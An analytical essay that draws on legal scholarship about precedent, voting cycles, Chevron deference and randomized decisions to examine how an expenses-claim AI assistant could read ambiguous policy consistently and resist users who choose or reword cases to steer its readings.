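Models 1 and 3 rank travel above work, Models 1 and 2 rank work above hours, and Models 2 and 3 rank hours above travel. Whichever rule the panel adopts, two of the three models would vote to replace it. The majority's preferences are inconsistent even though each model's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet identified this paradox in 1785. *How is Constitutional Law Made?* (George and Pushaw, 2002) reports that it was largely unknown until the economist Kenneth Arrow revived it.

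Some disagreements don't lead to a cycle. If Model 3 ranked work above travel, work would beat both other rules and the panel could settle on it.

The legal scholar Maxwell Stearns argues that precedent stops the cycling because it keeps a court from reconsidering an option it has already rejected. As Stearns (2013), in *Grains of Sand or Butterfly Effect*, explains, this lets whoever sets the order of the votes determine the result. With three options and no second chances, the panel votes twice:

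| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel or work | Travel | Travel or hours | Hours |
| Work or hours | Work | Work or travel | Travel |
| Hours or travel | Hours | Hours or work | Work |

An engineer who wants layovers to count as travel should therefore start with a dispute between the work rule and the hours rule. That vote eliminates the hours rule, the only one that would have beaten the travel rule.

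A voter who foresees this can vote against its own preference. Model 2 ranks travel last, so it could vote for hours over work, and hours would then beat travel. But the panel would again end up with a rule that a majority would replace.

### The same claims in a different order

The order of cases can matter even when each case has only two possible outcomes. Suppose one engineer does four hours of client work during a layover, and another spends four hours of a layover on call but nobody phones. Both layovers would count as work under Model 1 and as travel under Model 2. Under Model 3, the client work would count as work and the time on call as travel.

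Without precedent, the panel would decide by two votes to one that the first engineer was working and the second was traveling. But Models 1 and 2 treat the claims as alike in all relevant respects, so each will follow whatever the panel decides first.

| Claim decided first | Result | Result for the other claim | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client work | Work | Work | Model 1 by preference, Model 2 to follow precedent |
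| On call | Travel | Travel | Model 2 by preference, Model 1 to follow precedent |

If the engineer who was on call wants overtime, she should let her colleague file first, because the final rule depends on the order in which the cases arrive (path dependence).

Stearns (2000), in *Article III and Public Choice Theory*, finds the same pattern in two 1982 US Supreme Court cases about busing children to integrate schools. In *Washington v. Seattle School District No. 1*, the Court struck down a state ballot initiative that limited busing. In *Crawford v. Board of Education*, it upheld a similar amendment to California's constitution. According to Stearns, five justices thought the cases were indistinguishable, though they disagreed about the right result. The Court decided the cases on the same day, so neither was a precedent for the other. If the justices had followed precedent, both laws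 would have fallen had the Seattle case been decided earlier, and both would have survived had *Crawford* been decided earlier.

A single assistant that never votes can have the same problem. Suppose it would normally treat a layover with eight hours of client work as work and a layover with one email as travel, but its list of factors includes "client work" with no minimum hours. If it decides the eight-hour claim first, it ranks client work above being between flights, and must then pay overtime for the layover with one email. If it decides the email claim first, it adopts the opposite ranking, and the engineer who worked eight hours is reimbursed only for her meals.

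### Why a voting court can't promise consistency

Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor, thought it arbitrary for a constitution's meaning to depend on which case came first. His *Ways of Criticizing the Court* (1982) recommended relaxing precedent when judges hold three or more competing positions. He accepted that the Court would then contradict itself more often, because he thought this was better than entrenching a rule that most justices rejected.

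His argument relies on a theorem of Arrow's about ways of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow proved that no method can always meet all five of these conditions:

1. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
2. No single person determines every result.
3. The method works for any set of individual rankings.
4. The group's choice between two options depends only on how its members compare those two.
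5. The group's preferences are transitive, so they never form a cycle.

Easterbrook argues that a court has to satisfy the first four conditions, so it can't guarantee the fifth. Critics can fairly demand consistency from each justice, who controls his or her own votes, but not from the Court as a whole. He doesn't excuse contradictions on questions with only two possible answers. Under the theorem, a court can still be consistent in practice if its members' rankings happen not to produce a cycle.

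A company that replaces its panel with a single model can still have the voting problem if the model switches between readings. A model equally likely to use any of the three rankings in the first table would choose travel over work, work over hours, and hours over travel, each two-thirds of the time. To get the consistency that Easterbrook expects of a single judge, the company needs a model that keeps one ranking.

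### Do limits on who can sue help?

In US federal courts, plaintiffs need standing, which generally means showing that the defendant caused them an injury that a court can remedy. Stearns argues that this requirement makes the order of cases harder to manipulate, because lawyers can't invent the dispute they want and bring it whenever they like. The law still depends on the order of cases, but chance has more influence on that order. He doesn't claim that the justices created the rules for this reason.

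Litigants care about the order in which courts hear cases. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, challenged segregation in higher education before it attacked segregated public schools directly. But even experienced groups can misjudge the timing. The National Rifle Association tried to dissuade the lawyer Robert Levy from bringing the case that became *District of Columbia v. Heller*, which produced a ruling in favor of gun rights.

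The law professor Jonathan Siegel thinks standing only slightly hinders people who want to shape precedent. Interest groups can look for an ideal plaintiff, and activists can deliberately put themselves in a position to be injured. In 1961 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Connecticut's ban on contraceptives, but four years later it struck down the ban in a case brought by the same activists. Another law professor, Heather Elliott, objects that standing favors regulated businesses, which can easily show that a regulation costs them money. The people the regulation protects have more trouble getting into court, so they influence precedent less.

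Stearns replies that a delay of two to four years can change the result. The Supreme Court has gained a new justice every 1.89 years on average. He estimates a 55 percent chance that a member of a 5-4 majority will be replaced during a two-year delay, although the new justice may vote the same way. Two justices left between the Connecticut cases, and he finds it plausible that the earlier Court would have upheld the ban. In the lower courts, a delay of even a few months can mean that a different judge hears the case. In response to Elliott's objection, Stearns points out that the courts have also granted standing to rejected university applicants and criminal defendants.

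Stearns's reply shows that delays matter, but not that standing prevents much manipulation. A patient interest group could use the same delay to wait for friendlier judges. Stearns acknowledges that nobody can run a controlled test of his theory, and relies mainly on how well it explains the Court's standing decisions. George and Pushaw object that he tends to interpret the cases and the history to fit his thesis.

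A company could adopt a similar rule by letting only real claims create precedents. The assistant could still answer hypothetical questions, but its answers wouldn't bind it later. Even a small obstacle may be more useful here than in court, because a script could otherwise submit thousands of invented layovers until it found a promising first case. Under the rule, an engineer would have to take a trip to get a real layover. The rule would protect an online store less, because a customer could buy a $5 game just to create a dispute about refunds.

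### Users who keep coming back

Choosing the first case is most valuable to someone who expects many more like it. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) contrasts "one-shotters", such as accident victims, with "repeat players", such as insurance companies. An accident victim cares about the money at stake now, while an insurer may give up some of that money to get a better rule for its future cases. The insurer can settle cases that seem likely to produce a bad rule and take the promising ones to judgment. Settlements don't create precedents, so the law then develops mostly from cases the insurer was willing to let a court decide.

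Galanter quotes a study of disputes between car manufacturers and their dealers, which explains why a manufacturer might spend $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a case it could settle for $10,000. The manufacturer wanted guidelines for later disputes, while the dealer usually wanted compensation for a canceled franchise.

He also cites figures showing that the US government took only a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 percent of the appeals it brought, but appellants in general won about two-thirds, so being selective may have added little to its success.

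Later researchers disagree about how much repeat playing matters. *The two motifs of why the haves come out ahead* reports that many studies have confirmed that repeat players are relatively successful. But much of this research compares organizations with individuals, and organizations also tend to have more money. *A Classic at 25* argues that nobody has yet shown that repeat playing itself matters in litigation.

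For an expenses assistant, the repeat player might be an agency that files claims for the 200 contract engineers it supplies. Suppose the agency would gain $40 per layover if the assistant counted layovers as travel rather than work, or $8,000 over 200 trips. It has a weak $100 claim that might lead the assistant to count them as work. Withdrawing the claim costs the agency at most $100. If a stronger claim could later secure the travel reading, withdrawal is worthwhile whenever the weak claim has more than a 1.25 percent chance of setting an unfavorable precedent. An engineer with only one layover would file the claim.

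If the assistant didn't follow precedent, the agency couldn't use one request to set a favorable rule for later ones. *Why the "haves" do not necessarily come out ahead*, which examines a British ombudsman scheme, tentatively suggests that informal procedures give repeat players less opportunity to do this because their outcomes are less determinate. But users could again keep asking the assistant until they got the reading they wanted.

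### One small extension at a time

Users can also move a precedent gradually. Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* defines a slippery slope as a situation where a decision you might like makes others more likely to later make one you oppose. One of his mechanisms depends on people's tolerance of small changes. Judges have limited time and may not want to quarrel with colleagues over details, so they examine small departures from precedent less skeptically than large ones. A court can therefore move from A to B to C to D even though it would have refused to go straight from A to D.

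Suppose the assistant has paid overtime for a layover with eight hours of client work, and it treats any claim within an hour of a paid one as close enough to pay. An engineer with seven hours gets overtime, then one with six, and so on. By the eighth extension, the assistant is paying someone who did no work. It would have refused that claim if it had come right after the original one.

Nobody seems to have tested such a chain on an AI system, but it could work, since near-copies of a request had the most influence in Yao and colleagues' experiment.

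Larger steps can also lead to a result that the voters initially rejected. Volokh imagines nine justices deciding whether the government may ban insults. They can protect all insults, allow bans only on bigoted insults, or allow bans on any insult.

| Justices | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the other five | Protect all | Allow any ban | Bigoted insults only |
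| The rest of the five | Bigoted insults only | Protect all | Allow any ban |
| Four | Allow any ban | Bigoted insults only | Protect all |

A proposal to go directly from protecting all insults to allowing any ban would lose 5-4. But a majority would vote to allow bans on bigoted insults. After that, the justices who dislike treating some insults differently from others would join the four who want broader bans, and together they would allow any ban. That rule would then stand if even one justice who preferred the original rule followed precedent instead.

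The justices who wanted only the exception end up with the result they like least. They could write in their opinion that the exception goes no further, but this may not persuade colleagues who never accepted the distinction. Volokh considers slippery slopes a real risk that depends on the circumstances, and accepts that some first steps are worth taking anyway.

### Defenses against chosen cases

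Distinguishing can stop a gradual extension if the company sets a clear limit, such as four hours of client work. Without a limit, the assistant should at least compare each claim with the original precedent as well as the latest extension. One hour of work is far from the original eight, even if each step between them was small.

Distinguishing can also give users more readings to choose from. Suppose the 700 engineers with expensive meals all have evening layovers, and the other 300 have daytime ones. If the assistant treats the time of day as a relevant difference, the engineers can seek a travel precedent for evenings and a work precedent for days. Every engineer then collects $140, and the company pays $140,000 while following its precedents perfectly. The finance department should therefore be suspicious of a proposed factor that mainly separates people who gain from one reading from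 people who gain from the other.

The department can also overrule a precedent that users have manipulated. If one person makes that decision, it can't cycle between majorities. But Easterbrook points out that precedent preserves blunders when applied rigidly and does little to discourage new challenges when applied flexibly. If the department reconsidered a precedent whenever an engineer complained, engineers would take their repeated requests to the department instead.

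Scheduled reviews would be a reasonable compromise. In the opening example, the travel precedent costs $32,000 more than the work precedent. If the 1,000 layovers are spread evenly over a year, a review after six months would limit the extra cost to about $16,000. The reviewer would need to see how much each precedent has cost and who filed the claim that created it, since the claim may look ordinary by itself.

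Another option is to make early decisions provisional. The department could choose a temporary reading, have the assistant apply it to the first 50 claims, and then decide the question after reviewing all 50. No claim would set a precedent for the others, much as neither busing case was a precedent for the other. The department would also have to decide the claims together under one rule, or it might treat similar claims differently, as five justices thought the Supreme Court had done. But engineers couldn't rely on the temporary reading, and the agency could still fill the batch with its strongest claims.

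To prevent that, the company could base its precedents on cases that users didn't choose. The department should sample the company's travel records, which include trips for which nobody filed a claim. A random sample of submitted claims wouldn't be enough, because the agency would already have withdrawn its weak ones. The department could decide 20 layovers from the travel records together and publish the results before the assistant handled any claims. Users wouldn't choose invented cases either, but whoever wrote them could favor one reading through the facts they included.

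Stearns also gives 'lasting longer' as a reason to prefer precedents from unchosen cases. If a group wins a precedent only because it picked a favorable moment, its opponents have a good argument for reopening the question when conditions change. A company would face that argument whenever it replaced its model, since engineers could say that the old precedent reflected a lucky first claim and the old model's habits. A random sample may still lead to the $116,000 rule, but engineers who dislike it can't complain that a colleague arranged it.

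## What happened when US agencies could change their readings?

From 1984 to 2024, US federal agencies could adopt any reasonable reading of an ambiguous law and later switch to another. An assistant that may use any acceptable reading has much the same freedom, so those 40 years amount to a long, unplanned trial of switching between readings.

US agencies got the freedom to change their readings from the Supreme Court's decision in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a case about one such change. The Clean Air Act imposes extra requirements on a new or modified "stationary source" of pollution in areas where the air is too dirty. According to *Chevron Stare Decisis in a Post-Loper Bright World* (Nash, 2025), the Environmental Protection Agency under President Carter took a "stationary source" to be a single smokestack. Under President Reagan, the agency counted all the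 smokestacks at a plant as one source. A company could then renovate one smokestack without meeting the extra requirements if it offset any increase in pollution with cuts at another.

The Court upheld the new reading, using a test with two steps:

1. If Congress has directly addressed the question, the agency and the court must both follow what Congress decided.
2. If the law is silent or ambiguous, the court must accept the agency's reading as long as it is permissible, even if the court would have read the law differently.

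The test applied whether Congress had left the question to the agency on purpose, overlooked it, or failed to agree on an answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that any ambiguity counted as a sign that Congress had handed the choice to the agency. The test was also based on the assumption that agencies know their subjects better than judges do and are more accountable to voters.

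### A reading that changed with the White House

*National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005) extended this freedom to questions a court had already answered. An appeals court had held that internet access over cable was a "telecommunications service". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later decided it was only an "information service". The Supreme Court ruled that the earlier decision would have bound the FCC only if the appeals court had found the law unambiguous. The appeals court had picked the reading it thought best without ruling out others, so the FCC could choose a different one.

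The label matters because the FCC can regulate a telecommunications service much like a public utility. It can require net neutrality, which bars internet providers from blocking or slowing websites of their choosing. It can't impose these rules on an information service. The Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) traces how the FCC's reading changed.

| Year | FCC's reading of broadband access | What the courts did |
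|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Information service (cable only) | The Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | The D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
| 2018 | Information service | The D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | The Sixth Circuit set it aside in 2025 |

Each change came under a president of a different party from the one before. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal regulations, upheld opposite readings of the same words within about three years. Still, Jeffrey Sutton, the Sixth Circuit's chief judge, noted in 2024 that the information reading had been in force for all but three of the previous 28 years.

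Congress hadn't changed the law between the FCC's reversals, and an internet provider deciding whether to invest had to allow for the next one, whatever its cause. One could still argue that the FCC wasn't switching, because an election is a relevant change in the facts. If voters choose a president who favors net neutrality, the agency has a reason to adopt the reading that permits it, much as an expenses assistant would have a reason to change its reading if a new finance director wrote to it.

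### Why the Supreme Court ended the trial

The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron* in a dispute over who pays for the observers who collect data on Atlantic herring boats. The government had paid for them, but in 2020 it issued a rule that could make boat owners pay instead, at up to $710 a day. The law didn't address who should pay on these boats, and two appeals courts accepted the agency's reading.

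Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, relied mainly on a 1946 statute that tells courts to decide all relevant questions of law when they review an agency. He also rejected the idea that a law can have several permissible readings, saying that every statute has a best reading and a court can find it. If so, at least one of the FCC's two readings was wrong all along. The idea of a best reading is easier to accept for statutes, which courts have to settle one way or the other, than for an expense policy written without any thought of layovers.

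Roberts added that *Chevron* had made the law unstable. He wrote that it let an agency change its position on any ambiguity "as much as it likes", and left people who tried to plan around the agency's rules in "an eternal fog of uncertainty".

In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan replied that people had arranged their businesses, health care and education around agencies' readings. Overruling *Chevron* would unsettle those plans, including many based on rules that nobody had challenged in court. She also cited research finding that judges agreed with one another more often, and were less influenced by their politics, when they applied *Chevron* than when they interpreted the law afresh. The majority thought this unsurprising, since judges who reach the second step tend to agree that the agency wins.

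Both sides have a point about consistency, because *Chevron* made the law more uniform across the country but less stable over time. An agency's reading applied nationwide but could change after an election. When courts choose the reading, each may keep to its own while disagreeing with the others. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (Bressman and Stack, 2025) cites Daniel Hemel's argument that the new rule will lead to fewer reversals by agencies and more conflicts between courts. People who can choose where to sue can exploit those conflicts by picking a court whose reading favors them.

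The Court said that its past decisions upholding particular agency actions still stand. Nash asks whether an agency whose reading a court upheld under *Chevron* must keep that reading or may still choose among some or all of the reasonable ones. Nash objects that the second option would let some agencies keep a freedom that others had lost. The Sixth Circuit treated the 2005 ruling as protecting only the FCC's 2002 action, interpreted the law for itself and concluded that broadband is an information service. According to Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185 Open Internet Rule*, the court refused a rehearing in March 2025, and the rule's supporters decided in August not to go to the Supreme Court.

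### How often did agencies reverse themselves?

The justices who complained of instability pointed to a few famous reversals. Bressman and Stack, two law professors at Vanderbilt University, checked how common such reversals were. They searched for every D.C. Circuit decision from 2004 to the start of 2024 that upheld an agency's reading at *Chevron*'s second step. An agency learns from such a decision that the law is ambiguous, so it may choose another reading. If *Chevron* encouraged reversals, they should be easy to find after these decisions.

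They included only regulations that an agency had made by publishing a proposal and inviting public comments. This left 96 court decisions, some of which upheld more than one reading. They traced what the agency did to each regulation afterward. They counted a reversal only if the agency adopted a reading "wholly inconsistent" with the one the court had upheld, and found three.

| Question | Reading the court upheld | Reversal | What happened next |
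|---|---|---|---|
| Is broadband a telecommunications service? | No (upheld 2019) | 2024 | The Sixth Circuit set aside the new rule |
| Must certain union bodies file financial reports even if their member unions are all in the public sector? | Yes (upheld 2006) | 2010 | The Labor Department proposed a return to the old reading in 2019 but never completed it |
| Do students' debts help decide whether a course prepares them for "gainful employment"? | Yes (upheld 2016) | 2019 | The Education Department restored the rule in 2023 |

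All three reversals came after the White House had changed parties. Agencies amended most of the 96 sets of regulations, but usually in parts unrelated to the reading the court had upheld. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission increased the amount companies could raise each year under one exemption, from $50 million to $75 million, but kept the definition the court had approved.

The count of reversals may be slightly too low. The D.C. Circuit also upheld the FCC's 2015 reading, which the FCC dropped in 2018, and that change seems to fit the definition. Including it would make four reversals in 96 decisions, or about 4 percent instead of 3.

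Bressman and Stack's definition of a reversal leaves out changes that mattered a great deal to the people affected. The Fish and Wildlife Service removed gray wolves from the endangered species list in some states, then almost everywhere, then put most of them back after a court order. Bressman and Stack don't count this as a reversal, because the agency never gave up its court-upheld reading that it may remove part of a species from the list. That is the right choice for a study of interpretation, but the changes would still have made it hard for a rancher or a conservation group to plan.

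The sample also leaves out regulations that no court reviewed, changes that agencies made through guidance or in individual cases, and decisions from all other appeals courts. The study counts a reversal only if a court had upheld the earlier reading. That excludes the herring rule, which Bressman and Stack would call a reversal because the government had previously paid for observers. A regulation upheld in 2023 had little time to be reversed. The study therefore measures how well readings lasted after a court approved them, and agencies may have switched more often in the cases it leaves out.

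Even so, a reversal rate of 3 or 4 percent over two decades is very low for agencies that knew they could change their readings, which suggests that being free to switch doesn't always lead to frequent switching.

Even a few reversals by agencies can be expensive. The law professor Richard Pierce, who had defended *Chevron* for years, came to oppose it because of a handful of reversals on major issues. He argued that investors demand a higher return if they expect the government to change its policy. More than 90 percent of US households have broadband, so one unstable reading in the broadband industry could cost more than dozens of stable readings save elsewhere.

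### What may have held agencies back

To change a regulation, an agency normally has to publish its proposal, invite comments and answer the important ones. The attempt can stall, as the Labor Department's unfinished 2019 proposal did. Some scholars think this difficulty makes an agency's commitments more believable, since companies know it would be hard to back out. But procedure alone probably doesn't explain why reversals were so rare, because the number of new regulations stayed roughly constant for decades while the procedural requirements grew.

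Agencies also had to explain their changes of position. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a case about indecent broadcasts, the Supreme Court held that an agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing its position and give good reasons for the new one. It doesn't have to prove that the new reasons are better than the old, but it may have to give a more detailed explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied on the old policy.

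This duty can delay a change without preventing it. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit found the Labor Department's reading on union reports permissible but said the department hadn't properly explained why it had changed its reading. The department supplied the explanation, and a lower court upheld the reading in 2008. The duty also allows agencies to treat similar cases differently. In *Brand X*, a company objected that the FCC made telephone companies open their high-speed lines to competitors but exempted cable companies. The Court accepted the FCC's answer that customers now had more ways to get online than when it made the telephone rule.

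Agencies must also consider how people have relied on a policy before changing it. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), which Bressman and Stack quote, the Supreme Court said that an agency must take account of the serious reliance that a long-standing policy may have created. A case that Justice Neil Gorsuch has used against *Chevron* shows how a change can hurt people who relied on the old policy. A disabled veteran named Buffington got his benefits back automatically after one tour of duty. While he was away on the next, the Department of Veterans Affairs began requiring veterans to ask for their benefits back. He didn't know, and he lost money. Gorsuch argues that large companies can follow such changes and lobby over them, while ordinary people are caught by surprise.

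Bressman and Stack put more weight on incentives. Once a court has approved a regulation, the agency has little to gain from reopening the question unless the rule stops working. Congress seldom intervenes, so a reversal is most likely to come from a new president of the other party. They say the court's approval creates a settlement among Congress, the agency and the courts.

That is plausible, but their study can't isolate the effect of court approval because it has no comparison group. If agencies also rarely reversed regulations that courts hadn't reviewed, the difficulty of changing a regulation might be a better explanation. Procedural requirements, the need to give reasons, people's reliance on the rules and court approval all applied to these regulations at once.

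### What an AI system has and what it lacks

An expenses assistant has no public procedure for changing its readings unless the company gives it one. It can read a layover as travel at two o'clock and as work at three, without warning anyone and with no extra effort. The company could slow such changes by requiring the assistant to propose any new reading to the finance department, which would hear from the engineers before deciding.

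Giving reasons restrains the assistant much less than it restrains an agency, because a language model can produce a fluent justification for either reading in seconds. The agencies' explanations mattered because a court could reject them. For the assistant's explanations to matter, the finance department would have to read them and sometimes reject them. The *Fox* rule's other requirement, that an agency show it knows it is changing its reading, may be more useful. To meet it, an assistant has to look up its old reading, which many assistants have no record of. A company could use ordinary software to block any decision that departs from the recorded reading without saying so.

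Reliance is a different problem. An agency that proposes a new regulation hears from the people who would lose by it. When the assistant decides a claim, it hears only from the engineer who filed it, not from her colleagues who relied on the old reading.

Court approval is the easiest thing for a company to copy. The finance department could review and approve the assistant's first reading, and later sessions would treat the question as closed unless new evidence emerged about what the company meant. The agencies' record gives some reason to expect such approvals to last. A change of model would be the nearest equivalent to a change of president, since the new model may read the instruction the other way. An incoming administration has to repeal the old regulation before its own reading applies, but a new model could apply its reading immediately. The company should therefore give the new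 model the approved readings before it decides its first claim.

The agencies differ from an AI system in one way that makes them look safer. They changed their readings on purpose, usually because a new administration wanted a different policy. An assistant may switch by chance or because of how a request is worded, so it could be exploited even if it has no motive to switch. An internet provider also couldn't submit the same question to the FCC 300 times and keep the answer it liked. A regulation applies to everyone it covers, which leaves little room for cherry-picking while it is in force.

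Agencies also decide individual cases and answer private letters, as the IRS did with IBM and its competitor, and this work is much more like settling expense claims. In *Gutierrez-Brizuela v. Lynch* (2016), where Gorsuch first made his argument about instability, a man had relied on one reading of immigration law to stay in the country, and the government's immigration board then adopted another. Bressman and Stack left out decisions like these, so the low reversal rate they found comes from the agency work that least resembles an assistant's.

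## Does choosing a reading at random help?

When two readings of an instruction are equally acceptable, choosing between them at random seems natural. Whether this protects the company depends on what the assistant randomizes and how often. It could pick a reading at random for each request, or pick one at random once and keep it for every later case of the same kind, which is called fixed randomization. It could also use chance only to select which claims someone will check, and not to choose the reading.

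### A fresh draw for each request

Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. selection*, compares random choice with deliberate selection for an agent that has no preference between its options. If there is a preferential gap between the options, systematic randomization can lead to a money pump, which the agent can avoid by deliberately selecting one option. If the agent values the options equally, randomizing causes no loss.

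In the office chair example, if the dealer repeats every refused offer, an assistant that tosses a fair coin over each swap pays an average of one unit for every four offers, the same as the assistant that was equally likely to use either reading. Over 100 offers, the company loses about 25 units, and the loss is between 20 and 30 units about 97 percent of the time. An assistant that valued the two sets equally could safely toss a coin over free swaps, because it would never pay the fee.

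Choosing a reading deliberately protects the assistant only if its choices are consistent with one another. If it always accepted the free swap and always paid to reverse it, it would lose 50 units over 100 offers, twice as much as with the coin.

### Why people might pay for a coin toss

People often seem to want chance to decide when they are torn. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) asked participants to bet on the color of a ball drawn from one of two urns, only one of which had a known mix of colors. The known mix changed over 21 choices, and each time participants could let a fair random device pick the urn. Someone with a single estimate for the unknown urn should be indifferent between the urns at most once, but about half the participants chose the device repeatedly. Participants hardly ever did so in a similar experiment that replaced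 the unknown urn with a sure payment, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

Qiu and Ong (2017), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, went further by charging for randomization. One player proposed a division of €20, and the other could accept it or leave both with nothing. A player facing an unfair offer may be torn between taking the money and refusing to be treated badly. Players could set a probability for each option instead of choosing outright. Over 90 percent of participants did this at least once, and participants were willing to pay for it, especially when the probabilities were close to even.

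A coin toss can appeal in the same way to a cautious buyer who judges each option by its lowest expected score across the two readings. Each set of chairs scores 10 on one reading and 4 on the other, but a fair toss between the sets has an expected score of 7 on both. The buyer would pay almost three units for the toss because it raises the lowest expected score from 4 to 7.

This advantage disappears once the coin lands. The buyer then has one set of chairs, which scores low on one reading, and the same rule favors paying for another toss. A dealer who charged one unit per toss could keep selling them. The experiments didn't test this, because participants couldn't pay for a new draw after seeing the first result. A single toss may be worth having, but only for a buyer who will accept the result.

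### One draw that the assistant keeps

Fixed randomization makes the assistant keep whichever reading it draws. If it draws "durable", it ranks the sturdy chairs first, the sturdy chairs minus a fee second and the cheap chairs last, so it refuses the dealer's free swap. If it draws "cheap", it accepts the free swap and refuses to pay to reverse it. In both cases the assistant acts on a single ranking after the draw, so it doesn't pay for chairs it could have kept for free.

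The assistant has to draw one reading for the whole instruction. In the earlier example of chairs and desks, cheap chairs with sturdy desks scored worse on both readings than sturdy chairs with cheap desks. If the assistant tossed one coin for chairs and another for desks, it would buy the worse combination a quarter of the time. With one toss for both, it would buy either everything sturdy or everything cheap. Either purchase scores 15 on the reading it drew and 8 on the other.

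Fixed randomization also limits cherry-picking. The engineers can't have one layover count as travel and the next as work, because the same draw covers both. If the company makes the draw before anyone files a claim, the engineers also can't influence the result by choosing which claim to file first, as they could with precedent.

With one draw for everyone, the company does take a risk on its total bill. In the earlier example of 700 engineers with expensive meals and 300 with long hours, the bill would be either $116,000 or $84,000. Separate draws would keep it close to $100,000, but only if everyone accepted the first answer. A company that can't afford $116,000 should choose the work reading instead of leaving the choice to chance.

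An assistant that has settled on one reading can look as if it prefers that reading. In *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, Danan (2006) notes that an indifferent agent may always select the same option without liking it better. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1954 adding a small bonus to the option the agent keeps rejecting, and Danan formalizes a version of this small-improvement test.

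The test would be misleading for an assistant that had drawn "durable". A one-point bonus for the cheap chairs would raise their durability score only from 4 to 5, so the assistant would still buy the sturdy ones. An observer would conclude that it preferred them, although a coin toss had decided which reading it used. (Danan's proof assumes that the agent can compare all its options, so it doesn't cover this case.) The company should therefore record that it chose the reading at random. Otherwise, someone looking at a year of orders may take them as evidence of what the company meant by "good value".

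### Computing the draw from the case

An assistant with no memory of earlier sessions can still repeat a draw if it computes the draw from the claim. It can do this with a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.

*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) studies this technique for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. A stochastic classifier gives each case a probability of approval and then decides by chance. In the paper's example, a spam filter catches a message 99 percent of the time and decides afresh for each copy, so a spammer can send hundreds of copies and expect some to get through.

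Suppose the expenses assistant would approve a certain overtime claim 20 percent of the time. With hashing, it makes the decision as follows:

1. It computes a number between 0 and 1 from the details of the claim.
2. It approves the claim if the number is at most 0.2, and otherwise refuses it.
3. If the engineer submits the same claim again, it computes the same number and gives the same answer.

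Her chance of approval therefore stays at 20 percent no matter how often she sends the same claim, instead of rising to 89 percent over ten requests.

Cotter and colleagues point out that a spammer could still get through by sending many variants of a message that differ only in their spacing. The engineer could likewise add a space or write "6 hours" as "six hours", and the assistant would compute a new number. Ten variants would restore her 89 percent chance. If she knew the hash function and the cutoff, she could test the variants on her own computer and submit only one that worked. The company can prevent that by including a secret number in the calculation, but she could still submit the variants and see whether any worked.

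### Keeping similar cases together

One defense is to sort similar claims into groups and hash only the group's name. All the claims in a group then face the same cutoff, so changing the spacing makes no difference if the claim stays in its group. Cotter and colleagues warn that whoever designs the groups has to decide which claims are similar. Any two claims in different groups should differ enough to justify treating them differently.

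Larger groups also make it harder to match the original classifier's overall approval rate. If a thousand engineers file identical claims and each has a 50 percent chance of approval, a rule that always gives the same answer to the same claim must approve all of them or none. Cotter and colleagues prove that every deterministic classifier has this limitation. They wanted to preserve overall rates because some classifiers must meet targets, such as similar error rates for different groups of people. A company settling the meaning of "layover" has no reason to want half its layovers to count as travel, so it can use groups as large as it likes.

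*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) examines how often similar cases get different answers. It shows that hashing each case separately can be almost as bad as tossing a separate coin for each, and compares this with drawing one cutoff at random and using it for every case. It also proposes a compromise that uses a locality-sensitive hash, which is more likely to group two cases together the more alike they are.

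Suppose the assistant would approve one claim 50 percent of the time and a very similar one 52 percent of the time. The two claims are 0.05 apart on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). The methods give the following results for this example.

| How the assistant decides | Chance that the same claim gets different answers if submitted twice | Chance that the two similar claims get different answers |
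|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw for each request | 50% | 50% |
| Separate hash of each claim | 0% | 50% |
| Locality-sensitive hash | 0% | About 4% |
| One random cutoff for all claims | 0% | 2% |

With a single cutoff, the answers differ only if the cutoff falls between 50 and 52 percent. With the locality-sensitive hash, the claims have a 95 percent chance of being in the same group and getting the same cutoff. In the other 5 percent of cases, their answers differ about half the time.

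Wu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for whole sets of cases. Suppose a classifier's approval probabilities for any two cases never differ by more than the distance between the cases. Their compromise then has at least a 75 percent chance of giving both cases the same answer in at least 76 percent of the pairs that are no more than 0.05 apart. That would be useful for a spam filter that has to let through a certain share of messages. In an expenses system, though, nearly a quarter of similar pairs could still get different answers.

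A persistent user can also keep changing a claim until it lands in another group. As a better safeguard, Wu and colleagues suggest computing the hash from features other than those the classifier uses. A designer can then limit the hash to features that should affect how people are treated. For layovers, this would exclude the wording of the claim, the time of filing and the size of the receipts.

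The simplest version for the expenses assistant would hash only the name of the ambiguity, such as "layover: travel or work", together with the company's secret number. Every engineer would then get the same reading, as with a stored draw. But the assistant would still have to recognize the same ambiguity in different wording. If it filed one claim under "layover" and a reworded version under "overnight stay", the engineer would get a second draw.

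### Is it fair to decide by lot?

Suppose half the engineers would gain from the travel reading and half from the work reading, and the policy supports both equally well. If the finance director chooses, the losing half may suspect that the director favored friends or expects layovers too. A public coin toss would give both sides the same chance. Cotter and colleagues note that people often accept a lottery as fair, even when they lose, if they consider the procedure fair. Jury selection and military drafts are examples.

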